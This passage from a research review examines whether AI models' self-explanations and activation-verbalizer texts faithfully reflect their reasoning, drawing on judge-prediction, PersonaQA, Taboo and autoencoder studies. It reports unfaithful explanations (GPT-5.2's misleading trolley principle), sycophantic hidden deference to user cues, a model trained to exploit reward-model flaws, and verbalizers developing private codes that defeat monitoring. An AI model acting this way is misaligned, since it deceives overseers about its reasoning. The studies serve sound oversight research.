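| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved judges' predictions for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score. Larger Qwen models wrote more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models.

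No explanation could reach an NSG of 100%, because the target models sometimes give different answers when asked the same question again. A judge that always knew a model's most likely answer would reach an estimated NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, so this inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

NSG differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on Moral Machines, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9.4% and 2.9%. A high NSG on medical records is therefore weak evidence that explanations of moral choices help judges predict a model's answers.

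GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. In a dilemma where staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, it chose to stay on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. A judge that relied on the stated principle would predict the second choice incorrectly.

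Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading", but they count every case in which all five judges were wrong with the explanation. Some of those judges might have been wrong without it too, perhaps because the target model answered inconsistently or the judges shared a mistaken expectation. The rates in the last column are therefore upper limits on how often explanations turned all five judges' predictions from right to wrong.

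### Stronger judges gain less

The five judges did not benefit equally. The NSG column below follows from the two accuracies:

| Judge | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
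| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The stronger judges predicted best but gained less than half as many points from explanations as the weaker judges. Dividing each gain by the maximum possible gain narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, so NSGs from different judges are not directly comparable. (The figures for the last two judges come from about 20,000 predictions each, compared with 122,000 for the others.) The judges did largely agree on which target models had the more useful explanations, with a rank agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

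Much of the improvement came from reducing one bias, the judges' tendency to predict too often that a small change in the record would change the target model's answer. When the target model kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%.

If target models kept their answers on about 63% of the pairs, this correction would account for the whole 10.9-point gain of gpt-oss-20b, and the judge would be no better at detecting real changes. Telling the judge that models seldom change their answers over small differences might produce the same correction. Researchers could test this by adding that statement to the prompt for the judge that sees no explanation.

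Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the judge sees only the new question, without the original question or answer. They tested this on the Qwen 3 models, and the gains were again positive for all of them. But Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest score in the main experiment, now had the highest. This model gives nearly the same answer to everything, so a judge that sees one of its answers can guess the next. The gain over this baseline includes what the judge learns from the original answer, so the main design is better for grading explanations.

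### Another model's explanation helps almost as much

An explanation could help a judge without containing anything specific to the target model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with a substitute, written by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the original question. They used the three best models in each family, and judges then predicted the target model's next answer as before:

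| Target family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with substitutes | Substitute as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant but small. Judges without explanations were wrong about 29% of the time, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG means roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100.

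Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about its own decisions that an outside model lacks. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet listed the low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for the new record, which described someone with more education who had been at the company longer. All five judges predicted each model's answer correctly from that model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

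Part of this knowledge could come from the reasoning that many models write before answering, which an outside model does not see. But the Gemma models still had an advantage without writing such reasoning, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. When the researchers swapped explanations only between those last two models, at four levels of reasoning, the substitutes produced 72% to 90% of the NSG. The advantage therefore depends on which models supply the substitutes.

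The paper gives two different rules for excluding judges, and the choice between them could affect differences this small. The rule in the main text excludes judges from the families of both the target model and the model that wrote the explanation. The formulas in the appendix exclude only judges from the writer's family, which would give the two conditions different sets of judges. Because some judges are several points more accurate than others, this could shift the comparison by about a point of accuracy, as much as the advantage itself. This probably doesn't explain the Claude result, since none of the judges is a Claude model and the two sets would have had nearly the same average accuracy.

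Even if the advantage is real, it leaves the other nine tenths of the gain unexplained. The substitute explanations may also describe the target model accurately. Models trained on similar text have probably learned similar associations, for example that new employees leave more often than established ones. If both models rely on that association, either one's explanation is informative about the other. The target model's own explanation may then be entirely faithful, even though the judge could have got the same reasons from another model.

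Alternatively, the explanations may mostly prompt the judge to use its own knowledge. A text that mentions short tenure and low pay draws attention to the features that usually matter, and the judge can infer how they affect the answer. The text would also make the judge less likely to predict a new answer when a minor feature changes. It would have these effects whether or not the target model had used tenure.

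The substitute test cannot tell these possibilities apart, because in both cases a substitute works nearly as well as the original. Several additions to it could:

- Researchers could give judges a bare list of the features that usually matter, with no account of how they affect the answer. If the list helped as much as a full explanation, most of the gain would come from cues.
- They could report separately the pairs on which the target model and the substitute's author go on to give different answers. Shared reasons cannot help much there, so self-knowledge should show its largest advantage.
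- They could train a target model to follow an unusual rule, such as approving every applicant born in March. An outside model would have no reason to mention the rule, while a model with self-knowledge might report it.

The experiment by Mayne and colleagues does not establish their further conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The models that wrote the substitute explanations had not studied the target model's answers. Each was explaining its own answer to one question, which happened to match the target model's answer. An outside model that had seen a thousand of the target model's decisions might write a much better substitute.

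### Reasons, or missing facts?

A second experiment with substitutes gives almost the same proportion, but the judge in that experiment may have had too few facts. Hong and Roth (2026) used SQuAD 2.0 in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. SQuAD 2.0 is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer. The targets were three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each target answered one question about a passage and explained its answer. The judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted the target's answer to another question about the same passage.

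Step-by-step reasoning from a different model gave the judge 87% to 94% of the gain it got from the target model's own reasoning. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information relevant to the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the target model.

Their comparison of explanation types suggests what that information is. Besides reasoning and after-the-fact explanations, they tested feature attributions, which identify the parts of a text that most influenced an answer. The attribution method changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the target model's output. A template then presents the most influential sentence or word, or another model rewrites the finding as a fluent sentence. The table shows gains in exact matches, in percentage points, for one target model, Llama-3-8B:

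| Explanation | Judge: GPT-5 mini | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 | Student trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |

According to the paper, the judge sees the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes the passage gives the judge facts it needs for the second question, even if it reveals nothing about the target model.

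Other results fit this reading. Quoting a random sentence from the passage raised exact matches by about 4.5 points. Quoting the most influential sentence helped far more than rewriting it around the first answer, which leaves out other facts. For a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, the judge without an explanation predicted 1890. According to the target model's reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, so a judge that had read the passage would have been very unlikely to choose 1890.

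The last column of the table comes from a test in which missing facts should matter less. As in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, a student model learns to imitate the target model, with or without training on its explanations. It then answers new questions with access to the passage but no explanation. Training on influential sentences no longer helped, but training on step-by-step reasoning still raised the student's score by 15.3 points. For another target model, Mistral-7B, reasoning raised the score by only 3.3 points, less than the 4.3 points from after-the-fact explanations. Reasoning can therefore provide useful information beyond the facts in the passage, but how much varies greatly between models.

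The attributions also show that a judge's gain is a poor measure of faithfulness when explanations differ in form. An attribution may correctly identify the word that most influenced the target model and still be useless for predicting the model's answer to another question. The most helpful form of explanation also varies. Step-by-step reasoning helped judges most here, but on Mayne and colleagues' tables, the short explanations that Qwen models gave users helped judges more than reasoning about five times as long.

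### People gain confidence more than accuracy

In their earlier study, Hong and Roth compared model judges with people, using yes/no questions from StrategyQA. The target models were older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Three language models wrote some of the altered questions, and the researchers created others by making fixed types of edits, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact.

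Explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger judge had less room to improve because, without explanations, it was already right on 62.7% of the questions with an added fact, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

The accuracy of 28 human participants, who saw only explanations by GPT-4, rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

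The contrast with the model judges may be partly due to scoring. The weaker judge's 40.5% is worse than a coin toss, and Hong and Roth report separately how often judges offered a guess, so the overall score probably counts a refusal to guess as an error. If so, an explanation could raise a judge's accuracy just by making it more likely to answer, while the human participants had to guess every time. The gains of 15 and 30 points would then partly reflect the same increase in confidence that the people reported.

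The participants' notes show that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. In one case, though, an explanation misled a participant. GPT-4 had compared the dangers of delivering mail with those of more dangerous jobs. The new question was about police officers, and the participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

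On the items that people answered, the model judge gave the same yes/no prediction as the human about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues had found a closer match on StrategyQA, where GPT-4's agreement with individual workers was 0.486 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.504 between workers. But those workers had the narrower task of deciding what the explanation implied. A model may substitute well for a person in that task but poorly in predicting behavior more freely.

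The study also found a bias opposite to the one in the tables. Judges often assumed that the target model would repeat its first answer, and explanations generally made them less likely to assume this. Explanations reduced predicted changes on the tables but increased them here, so their effect cannot just be to make judges expect the same answer.

The effect was largest where GPT-4's first answer had been wrong. In those cases, explanations reduced repetition by 20 to 30 percentage points on altered questions written by language models. Hong and Roth regard this as a desirable correction, but the judge's task is to predict GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A knowledgeable judge that detects an error in an explanation may predict the right answer to the next question, and this prediction is wrong if GPT-4 repeats its error. To distinguish desirable corrections from such wrong predictions,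 researchers would need to report accuracy separately for the cases in which the target model repeated its error.

### Does training on these predictions teach faithfulness?

If explanations often fail to help judges, developers could train models to write better ones. Hase and Potts made the most extensive attempt. Their training improved judges' predictions far more for cues, such as a professor's opinion, than for general alterations of the question.

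In training, a judge first reads the target model's reasoning and predicts that model's answer to the altered question. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning until the judge predicts correctly, up to ten times. The target model then learns to imitate the successful versions and avoid the failed ones. Examples count five times as much if the reasoning changed the judge's prediction.

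The experiments with cues provide good evidence that the trained models became more truthful about themselves. One question asked whether it was unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user added that the answer was probably "no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" without mentioning the user's view. After training, it argued for "yes" and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model does answer "yes" when the user's remark is removed, which is consistent with this explanation.

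The improvement also extended to cues that were not used in training. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on other sets of science, ethics and medical questions. Asking for honest reasoning helped much less than training. The best of four prompts, which described the test to the model, raised the score by about 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

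The models still learned fairly narrow skills. Training on cues that argued against an answer raised the score only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favor of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Learning to report cues did not improve explanations on the general alterations, nor did training on those alterations improve the reporting of cues. In another experiment, the cue appeared only in the altered question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react. It could not tell which cue to discuss and often picked the wrong one.

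The method keeps only the rewrites from which the judge predicts correctly, so it could also teach a model to use whatever wording works on that particular judge. In one example, a father has stopped taking his son camping because the boy can swim, and the model must decide whether this is a reasonable justification. The altered question replaces "can swim" with "cannot swim". After training, the model's reasoning added that being unable to swim would be no obstacle to camping, which was what the judge needed to predict the model's answer to the altered question. The judge rewards this addition equally whether it reflects how the model decides or the model has learned to cover the alterations it is likely to face, and either may be true here.

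The judge's prior knowledge also limits the training. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, Hase and Potts had trouble finding general alterations on which the judge and the target model disagreed. The judge therefore predicted well without the reasoning, and training brought no improvement.

Hase and Potts got similar improvements with two different judges, so the method does not depend on a particular one. But each experiment appears to use the same judge for training and testing. They would learn more by training a model with one judge and testing its explanations on the other, and on people. If the improvement carried over, the explanations would probably contain information that any careful reader could use. If it shrank, some of the original improvement would have come from the model learning what its first judge responds to.

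## Do texts about a model's activations report its knowledge or the reader's?

Mayne and colleagues could not tell why another model's explanation helped judges almost as much as the target model's own. The two models may have had the same reasons, or the judges may have filled in the reasons themselves. To separate these possibilities, researchers need facts available to the target model but not to the reader. Work on translating a model's internal activity into text provides such facts.

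As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations hold what the model has worked out so far, but people can't read them directly. A verbalizer is a second language model that takes in an activation and either describes it or answers questions about it. Some methods add a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

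Like a judge, a verbalizer has prior knowledge. When asked for a person's favorite food, it may read the answer from the activation or guess a likely one. If it guesses, its own knowledge gets into the explanation before any judge grades it. This is easier to test for than a judge's use of prior knowledge, because experimenters control both what the target model has learned and what it reads. They can train the target model on invented facts, and a verbalizer that has never seen those facts can report them reliably only by reading the activations.

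### What the input text already gives away

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes needs no training. It inserts one activation into a language model as the model processes a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and the model then completes the prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every input token. The target model was either Llama-3.1-8B ("Llama3") or Ministral-8B, and in the main tests the verbalizer was a copy of the same model.

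The questions came from earlier work on verbalizers and covered six subjects, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. The target model might read a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer would have to name the dollar. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. These are the average accuracies, where 1 is perfect:

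| Method | What it receives besides the question | Llama3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The ordinary model did at least as well as either verbalizer, even though the scoring favored Patchscopes, which had several attempts at each question and passed if any contained the answer. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reveals the target model's knowledge. The verbalizers did use the activations, which were their only source for the fact that the text was about the United States, but they could then name the dollar from their own knowledge.

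*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortcut, known as text inversion, in which the verbalizer works out the text from the activations and then answers from the text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input from the activations of every token, then gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama3 along with the questions. This procedure averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. The result shows that LIT could achieve its score through text inversion, but does not prove that it works this way.

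### Facts that only the target model has learned

To rule out the shortcut, Li and colleagues built a test called PersonaQA:

1. They invented people and gave each one a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game.
2. They generated biographies and interviews that contained these facts and trained a target model on them. The verbalizer did not see them.
3. They had the target model read a text that named one of the people but gave none of the facts, and recorded its activations.
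4. They gave the verbalizer the activations and a question, such as which country the person came from.

The test has three versions, which differ in how much a name gives away:

| Version | Can a reader guess the facts from the name? | Ordinary model, country | LIT, country | LIT, average of all six facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Often, because the facts fit the name's associations | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
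| Shuffled | Only by luck, because the facts no longer fit the names | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | No, because the names and facts are made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer's accuracy fell almost to zero when the name was no longer a clue, so the score of 0.72 would be misleading on its own. The verbalizer reported none of the made-up facts, although Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned them.

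In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts the target model had learned, so it was following the associations of the name. Some of Lee's judges similarly kept to their own knowledge when the reference answer contradicted it. The verbalizer's lead over the ordinary model in the original version (0.72 against 0.36) is probably not evidence that it read the activations either, because LIT training teaches short answers, while the ordinary model often used up the 20 tokens that counted without naming the country.

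The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. To report an invented food, the verbalizer must produce a word that is new to it. The fact may also be weakly represented or absent in the activations when the target model has read only a name. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads activations directly, on a version with at most ten possible values for each kind of fact. The probe found the right value 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations seem to contain a little of the information.

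The clearest evidence comes from teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer. Li and colleagues first used a target model that had learned the same facts, and then one that knew nothing about them. The averages over the six kinds of fact are:

| Verbalizer that has learned the facts | Target model knows the facts | Target model does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

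The target model's knowledge made no visible difference. LIT named the right food 45% of the time for people the target model had no knowledge of, so an auditor who read those answers would credit the target model with knowledge that only the verbalizer had. Some of the answers could be lucky guesses, because a verbalizer that has learned the invented foods has few to choose from.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may read activations better. They also relied mostly on questions, which encourage an answer even when the activation doesn't contain one, though Li and colleagues report the same trends on other tasks. It did not help to choose a verbalizer from another model family so that it would share less knowledge with the target model. Ministral, trained with LIT to read Llama3's activations, had an accuracy between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six original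 subjects.

### Some of the target model's knowledge does get through

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) got better results with more varied training in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions, as LIT does. They trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes/no classifications and predicting nearby words. They rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and used oracles that had never seen activations from a model trained on the invented facts.

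For the three openly available target models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Part of the smaller increase could come from the oracle's tendency to give short, definite answers, as with LIT. The Haiku result is harder to explain unless the oracle reads some of the target model's knowledge.

Nobody knows how high a perfect reader could score. The openly available target models answered more than 80% of direct questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not hold the facts robustly.

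Another test used models trained to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that did not reveal the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Such a prompt gives no reason to expect "moon" over "gold", so a verbalizer's prior knowledge is of little help.

Oracles also give wrong answers confidently. Bauer and colleagues reduced this problem on the secret-word task by sampling ten answers and keeping an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. The kept answers were 94.3% accurate, up from 46.6%, but covered only 19.4% of the items. Agreement is weaker evidence when the verbalizer has a strong expectation, because a verbalizer that infers a person's country from their name could give the same wrong answer ten times.

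### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by adding a reconstructor. A verbalizer turns one activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor produces a new activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the target model, and training rewards the pair for making the new activation resemble the original.

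The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always gives the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the target model and produce nonsense at first, so both need initial training. For this, Claude Opus 4.5 reads many text snippets and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write such descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the descriptions. Reinforcement learning then improves the reconstructions, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style.

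Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, and that the verbalizer could add inferences that are not in the activation. They found that its texts often contain false statements about the input, though usually on the right theme. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage did not mention. They advise readers to look for recurring themes and to check important findings by other methods.

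Some of the researchers' own checks are encouraging. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

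In a larger test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Developers had trained this version of Haiku on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), then trained it to exploit those flaws. The verbalizer's output sometimes named the study, which helped the agent find the cause without access to the training data.

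But that verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the study. As in the experiment where Li and colleagues taught their verbalizer the facts, a correct statement could come from the verbalizer rather than the activation. Verbalizers for a later layer did not mention reward models, although they presumably started with the same knowledge, so the activation probably mattered too. Either source is useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but only the activation can show that the model was using the knowledge at that moment.

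The cleaner test is to apply a verbalizer to a model whose secret it could not have inherited. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with twelve Taboo models, each concealing the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had trained only on the original models, yet they stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. Some of these successes could be guesses from the hints if the text included them.

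In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) verbalized the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. Subtracting the original model's activation should remove much of what the two models share, including their knowledge of the input, and leave what the Taboo training added.

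### How a false description can get a good score

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. It does not show that the text describes the activation correctly. Suppose the target model is reading about Korean history and the verbalizer writes that the passage mentions King Jungjong, which it does not. This could happen in several ways:

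| Failure | What happens in the example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge fills the gap | The activation indicates Korean history, and the verbalizer adds a king it knows about | Use facts that only the target model has learned |
| The general topic is enough | The reconstructor gets what it needs from "Korean history", so the wrong king does no harm to the score | Change the king's name and see whether the reconstruction gets worse |
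| The pair develops a private code | The verbalizer writes "Jungjong" to signal something else, such as a formal style, and its reconstructor has learned what this means | Give the text to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer |

Filling gaps and relying on the topic can occur together. The false detail comes from prior knowledge, and training does not remove it because the reconstructor relies on the topic. A code is different because the false word carries real information, but not the information a human reader would take from it.

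### Most details barely affect the reconstruction

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the texts produced by a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The audit replaces one claim at a time with a false alternative and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If the reconstruction gets worse by more than a set threshold, Dingeto counts the claim as "grounded", meaning the reconstruction depends on it.

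The original texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. Yet only 4.2%, 2.1% or 1.6% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, depending on the threshold. Paraphrasing the texts barely harmed the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The score therefore depended on the texts' general meaning and very little on their details.

Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound. In a separate check using a topic the activation was known to contain, the reconstruction method detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be nearer 8%, but this is only a rough estimate because the two procedures differ. A claim can also be true without affecting the reconstruction, so the result does not mean that 98% of the claims were false.

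The activations seem to contain few of the details. Linear probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. When a verbalizer states a detail that is not in the activation, the obvious source is the verbalizer's own knowledge of what such texts usually contain. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the input says that a performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly indicates that the text is giving someone's real name, but its versions of the name include "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

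Zhang and Turner took this to an extreme in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). For the warm start, they asked Claude to write false statements about each text. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal start. But Claude Opus 4.8 checked the autoencoder's claims against the input and judged 99.3% of them false or implausible. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

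This may be partly because the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the input correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder using only the last paragraph of each starting description, the one about the final word, and it reached 0.67. They also suggest that the false statements may vary with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to interpret.

Lek and colleagues found that the input text did not support, or directly contradicted, 76% to 93% of the claims from four released autoencoders. When they retrained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. Lek and colleagues compared the claims only with the input text, so an unsupported claim may still describe something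 represented in the target model's activations.

The texts also became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge a question about the input, along with either the right text or the verbalizer's text for a very similar input with a different answer. For example, the inputs could be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question could be who lent the book. The judge has the same prior knowledge in both cases, so an advantage for the right text must come from its content.

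The right text's advantage over the near miss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the judge assigned to the correct answer with each text. The advantage was about 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The right text therefore typically made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the near miss did, up from 2 to 3 times. The topic alone cannot explain this, because the two inputs have the same topic. Training evidently adds both information about the particular input and false details, and a reader of a single text cannot easily tell them apart.

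### False words that work as a code

Dingeto found private codes in a simpler setting, where a small model reads stories and market reports made by filling the blanks in fixed templates, so the true content of every blank is known. Such a code could arise if, for example, the verbalizer wrote "the door is green" whenever a story took place in winter. The reconstructor would learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the activation well, but a person reading the text would be misinformed about the door and wouldn't learn that the story takes place in winter.

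Standard training produced such codes in all five runs. In the blanks where they appeared, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. One code used a blank that the target model had not yet reached when the activation was recorded, so the verbalizer had no access to the blank's contents.

To confirm that these were codes, Dingeto gave the texts to a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. In the blanks with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. A reconstructor trained on differently worded texts gave similar results.

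Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the verbalizer's texts, shuffling the paragraphs and translating the texts into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so there was little sign of information hidden in the phrasing or word order. But a paraphrase of "the door is green" keeps its meaning, and that meaning can still serve as a code, so the test doesn't rule out the kind of code that Dingeto found.

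In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, Denamganaï (2026) checked whether released autoencoders for two larger models use private codes. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different family of autoencoders could use the texts as well as the verbalizer's own reconstructor. For Gemma-3-12B, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests a partly private code. Private codes therefore occur outside artificial stories, but not in every autoencoder.

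Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can rule them out. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "king" and "queen" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. The reconstructions and the score stay the same, but a person who reads the text gets the wrong meaning.

### Can the texts reveal more than the input?

The best evidence for verbalizers comes from a test in which a verbalizer's descriptions of the target model's activations helped that model more than the input text did. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. Qwen3-8B received either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations recorded while it read the text. They worded the question in 32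 ways, and for almost every wording the model was more accurate with the descriptions.

Simple text inversion cannot explain this, because the same model did worse with a perfect copy of the text. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen3-8B recognizes these attributes while reading but cannot reliably report them when asked. This is plausible, since an author's age or native language helps to predict the next word, while assistant training does little to encourage a model to mention them.

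Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions, so the information was also available in the text. The verbalizer had trained extensively to describe texts from their activations, and its descriptions may have helped because it had become better than ordinary Qwen3-8B at detecting signs of age or period. Researchers could test this by training another copy of Qwen3-8B similarly, with the text itself as input. If its descriptions helped as much, the improvement would come from the training and not from knowledge hidden in the activations.

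Accuracy in this test also means being right about the author, not about the target model. If a verbalizer correctly inferred from clumsy phrasing that the author was Japanese, it would score a point whether or not the target model had made that inference.

Most of the improvement came in the first 100 training steps. After that, the scores for a book's period and for hidden steps in mathematics problems declined, even as the reconstructions continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a judge reward statements that the input supported and penalize those it contradicted. They used the judge only briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the texts vague. Such a judge can check only claims about the input, so it helps little with claims about the model's reasoning.

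### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Overseers would use these texts to decide what a model was doing, which means choosing between competing accounts. Denamganaï tested this by writing a short, true account of a conversation and several rivals that each changed one or two claims. A judge then ranked the accounts using the verbalizer's text, the conversation itself or other evidence. The score resembles the normalized gain of Mayne and colleagues:

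monitorability gain = (score with the right evidence − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

With shuffled evidence, the judge sees text from a different conversation. Subtracting the judge's score with shuffled evidence removes whatever it could guess from the accounts alone, for example because the true account sounds more natural.

For Qwen2.5-7B, methods that used the verbalizer's text or the activation could identify which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74%. Picking the true account from similar alternatives was much harder. A language model judge that read the verbalizer's text gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, so the problem is not limited to autoencoders.

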